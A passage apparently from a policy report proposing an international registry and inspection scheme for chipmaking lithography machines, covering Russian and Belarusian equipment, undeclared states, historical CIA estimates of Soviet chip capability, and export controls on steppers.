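| 90 nm scanner | Light entry | Who has the contract? | A complete prototype, or an immersion design |
| 11.2 nm EUV machine, including Fillit | Light entry | Is there a demonstrator? | The first pattern printed on a wafer |
| Multi-beam machine and Orel-7 | Light entry | Who holds any hardware? | A complete machine |

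The electron-beam machines are in the yearly tier because of their resolution. They may matter most as mask writers, so the yearly update should include how many masks they produced and for which steppers.

Inspectors could set the baseline in one trip to about six places: ZNTC, NM-Tech, Mapper, Otraslevye Resheniya, the EUV laboratory in Nizhny Novgorod and, if Belarus agreed, Planar's workshops in Minsk. Two inspectors spending two days at each would need 24 working days between them, plus travel, which is a small commitment compared with UNSCOM's.

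Belarus complicates the export rule because every delivery from Planar to ZNTC could count as an export. If both states joined, they should declare a joint program and report transfers between them once a year. If only Russia joined, it should declare every stepper, lens and stage that arrives from Planar. The treaty would have to define an import as anything that crosses the border, with or without a customs declaration.

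The immersion scanners that FAB-300 will need fall outside these tiers. Russia would import them, so they belong in the main registry from the day they arrive, and their entries can be checked against the seller's records.

### A member that declares nothing

A member with no lithography program should have to say so in a signed declaration. The declaration should also name the institutes and companies the member asked, because a ministry may not know about a university's prototype or a military project.

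How far to trust the answer depends on how open the state is. A declaration of "none" from India could reasonably stand without a visit. For North Korea, inspectors would need access. If they could go where they wanted and had an 80% chance of finding any program, a search without result would reduce the 10% chance assumed earlier to:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

The entry could then change from "unknown" to "none found", with the date and the places visited.

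If a member has sent no declaration after a reminder and another 60 days, registry staff should enter their own estimate, mark it "undeclared" and put the state in the inspection tier. If such members were treated more lightly than those that declare honestly, states with something to hide would not declare.

Putting a state in that tier doesn't give inspectors access. The IAEA concluded that nobody can effectively check whether a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from the state. But the other members can withhold benefits such as AI chips and chipmaking equipment until the state submits its declaration.

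### States outside the treaty

If a state never joins, the registry should still have an entry for it, based on public records and on what members report about sales, parts and repairs. The registry should clearly label the entry as neither confirmed nor accepted by that state.

American intelligence on the Soviet chip industry gives some idea of how accurate such an entry might be. In a public 1982 report, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired hundreds of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. It estimated that this equipment and the related know-how, if combined, could meet all the Soviet military's need for high-quality chips. In a 1985 study, since declassified, it found that Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared about five years after the originals.

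The five-year lag fits the evidence that Planar was only a few years behind the established makers on resolution in 1992. The 1982 estimate is harder to judge because it described what the equipment could do if everything worked together. The Soviet industry never caught up, even with Western machines, so the estimate was a poor guide to what the industry would achieve with the equipment. Neither figure is a count of Soviet-built steppers, so they are a limited test for a registry.

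The difference between the two estimates still suggests a way to monitor a state outside the treaty. Outsiders can buy a finished chip, open it and measure its features under an electron microscope, so analysts should collect chips made in the state's factories every year. A sudden move from 130 nm to 65 nm would be strong evidence of progress, although it wouldn't show whether the factory had used a domestic or an imported machine.

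Members would also have to decide what to sell to such a state. The export controls in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues are clearly justified for EUV and immersion scanners and their parts. Controls can work when inspectors are present. The United Nations (2006) reported high confidence that monitoring Iraq's imports and exports had kept dual-use goods out of banned programs. Without inspectors inside the country, members would see only what their own companies shipped.

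The case for withholding old steppers is weaker. A refurbished machine comes with a serial number and a known specification, while refusing the sale may encourage the kind of domestic program that is hardest to track. But old steppers can make chips for weapons, and governments that sanction Russia for its war in Ukraine won't supply them just to improve a registry. Members could offer refurbished steppers and spare parts to states that aren't under such sanctions in return for joining.

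If the state joins later, registry staff would use its existing entry as the sealed estimate for checking its first declaration. Until then, a member that buys one of the state's machines should declare the purchase as soon as it signs the contract, since the member may be the only party willing to let inspectors examine the machine.
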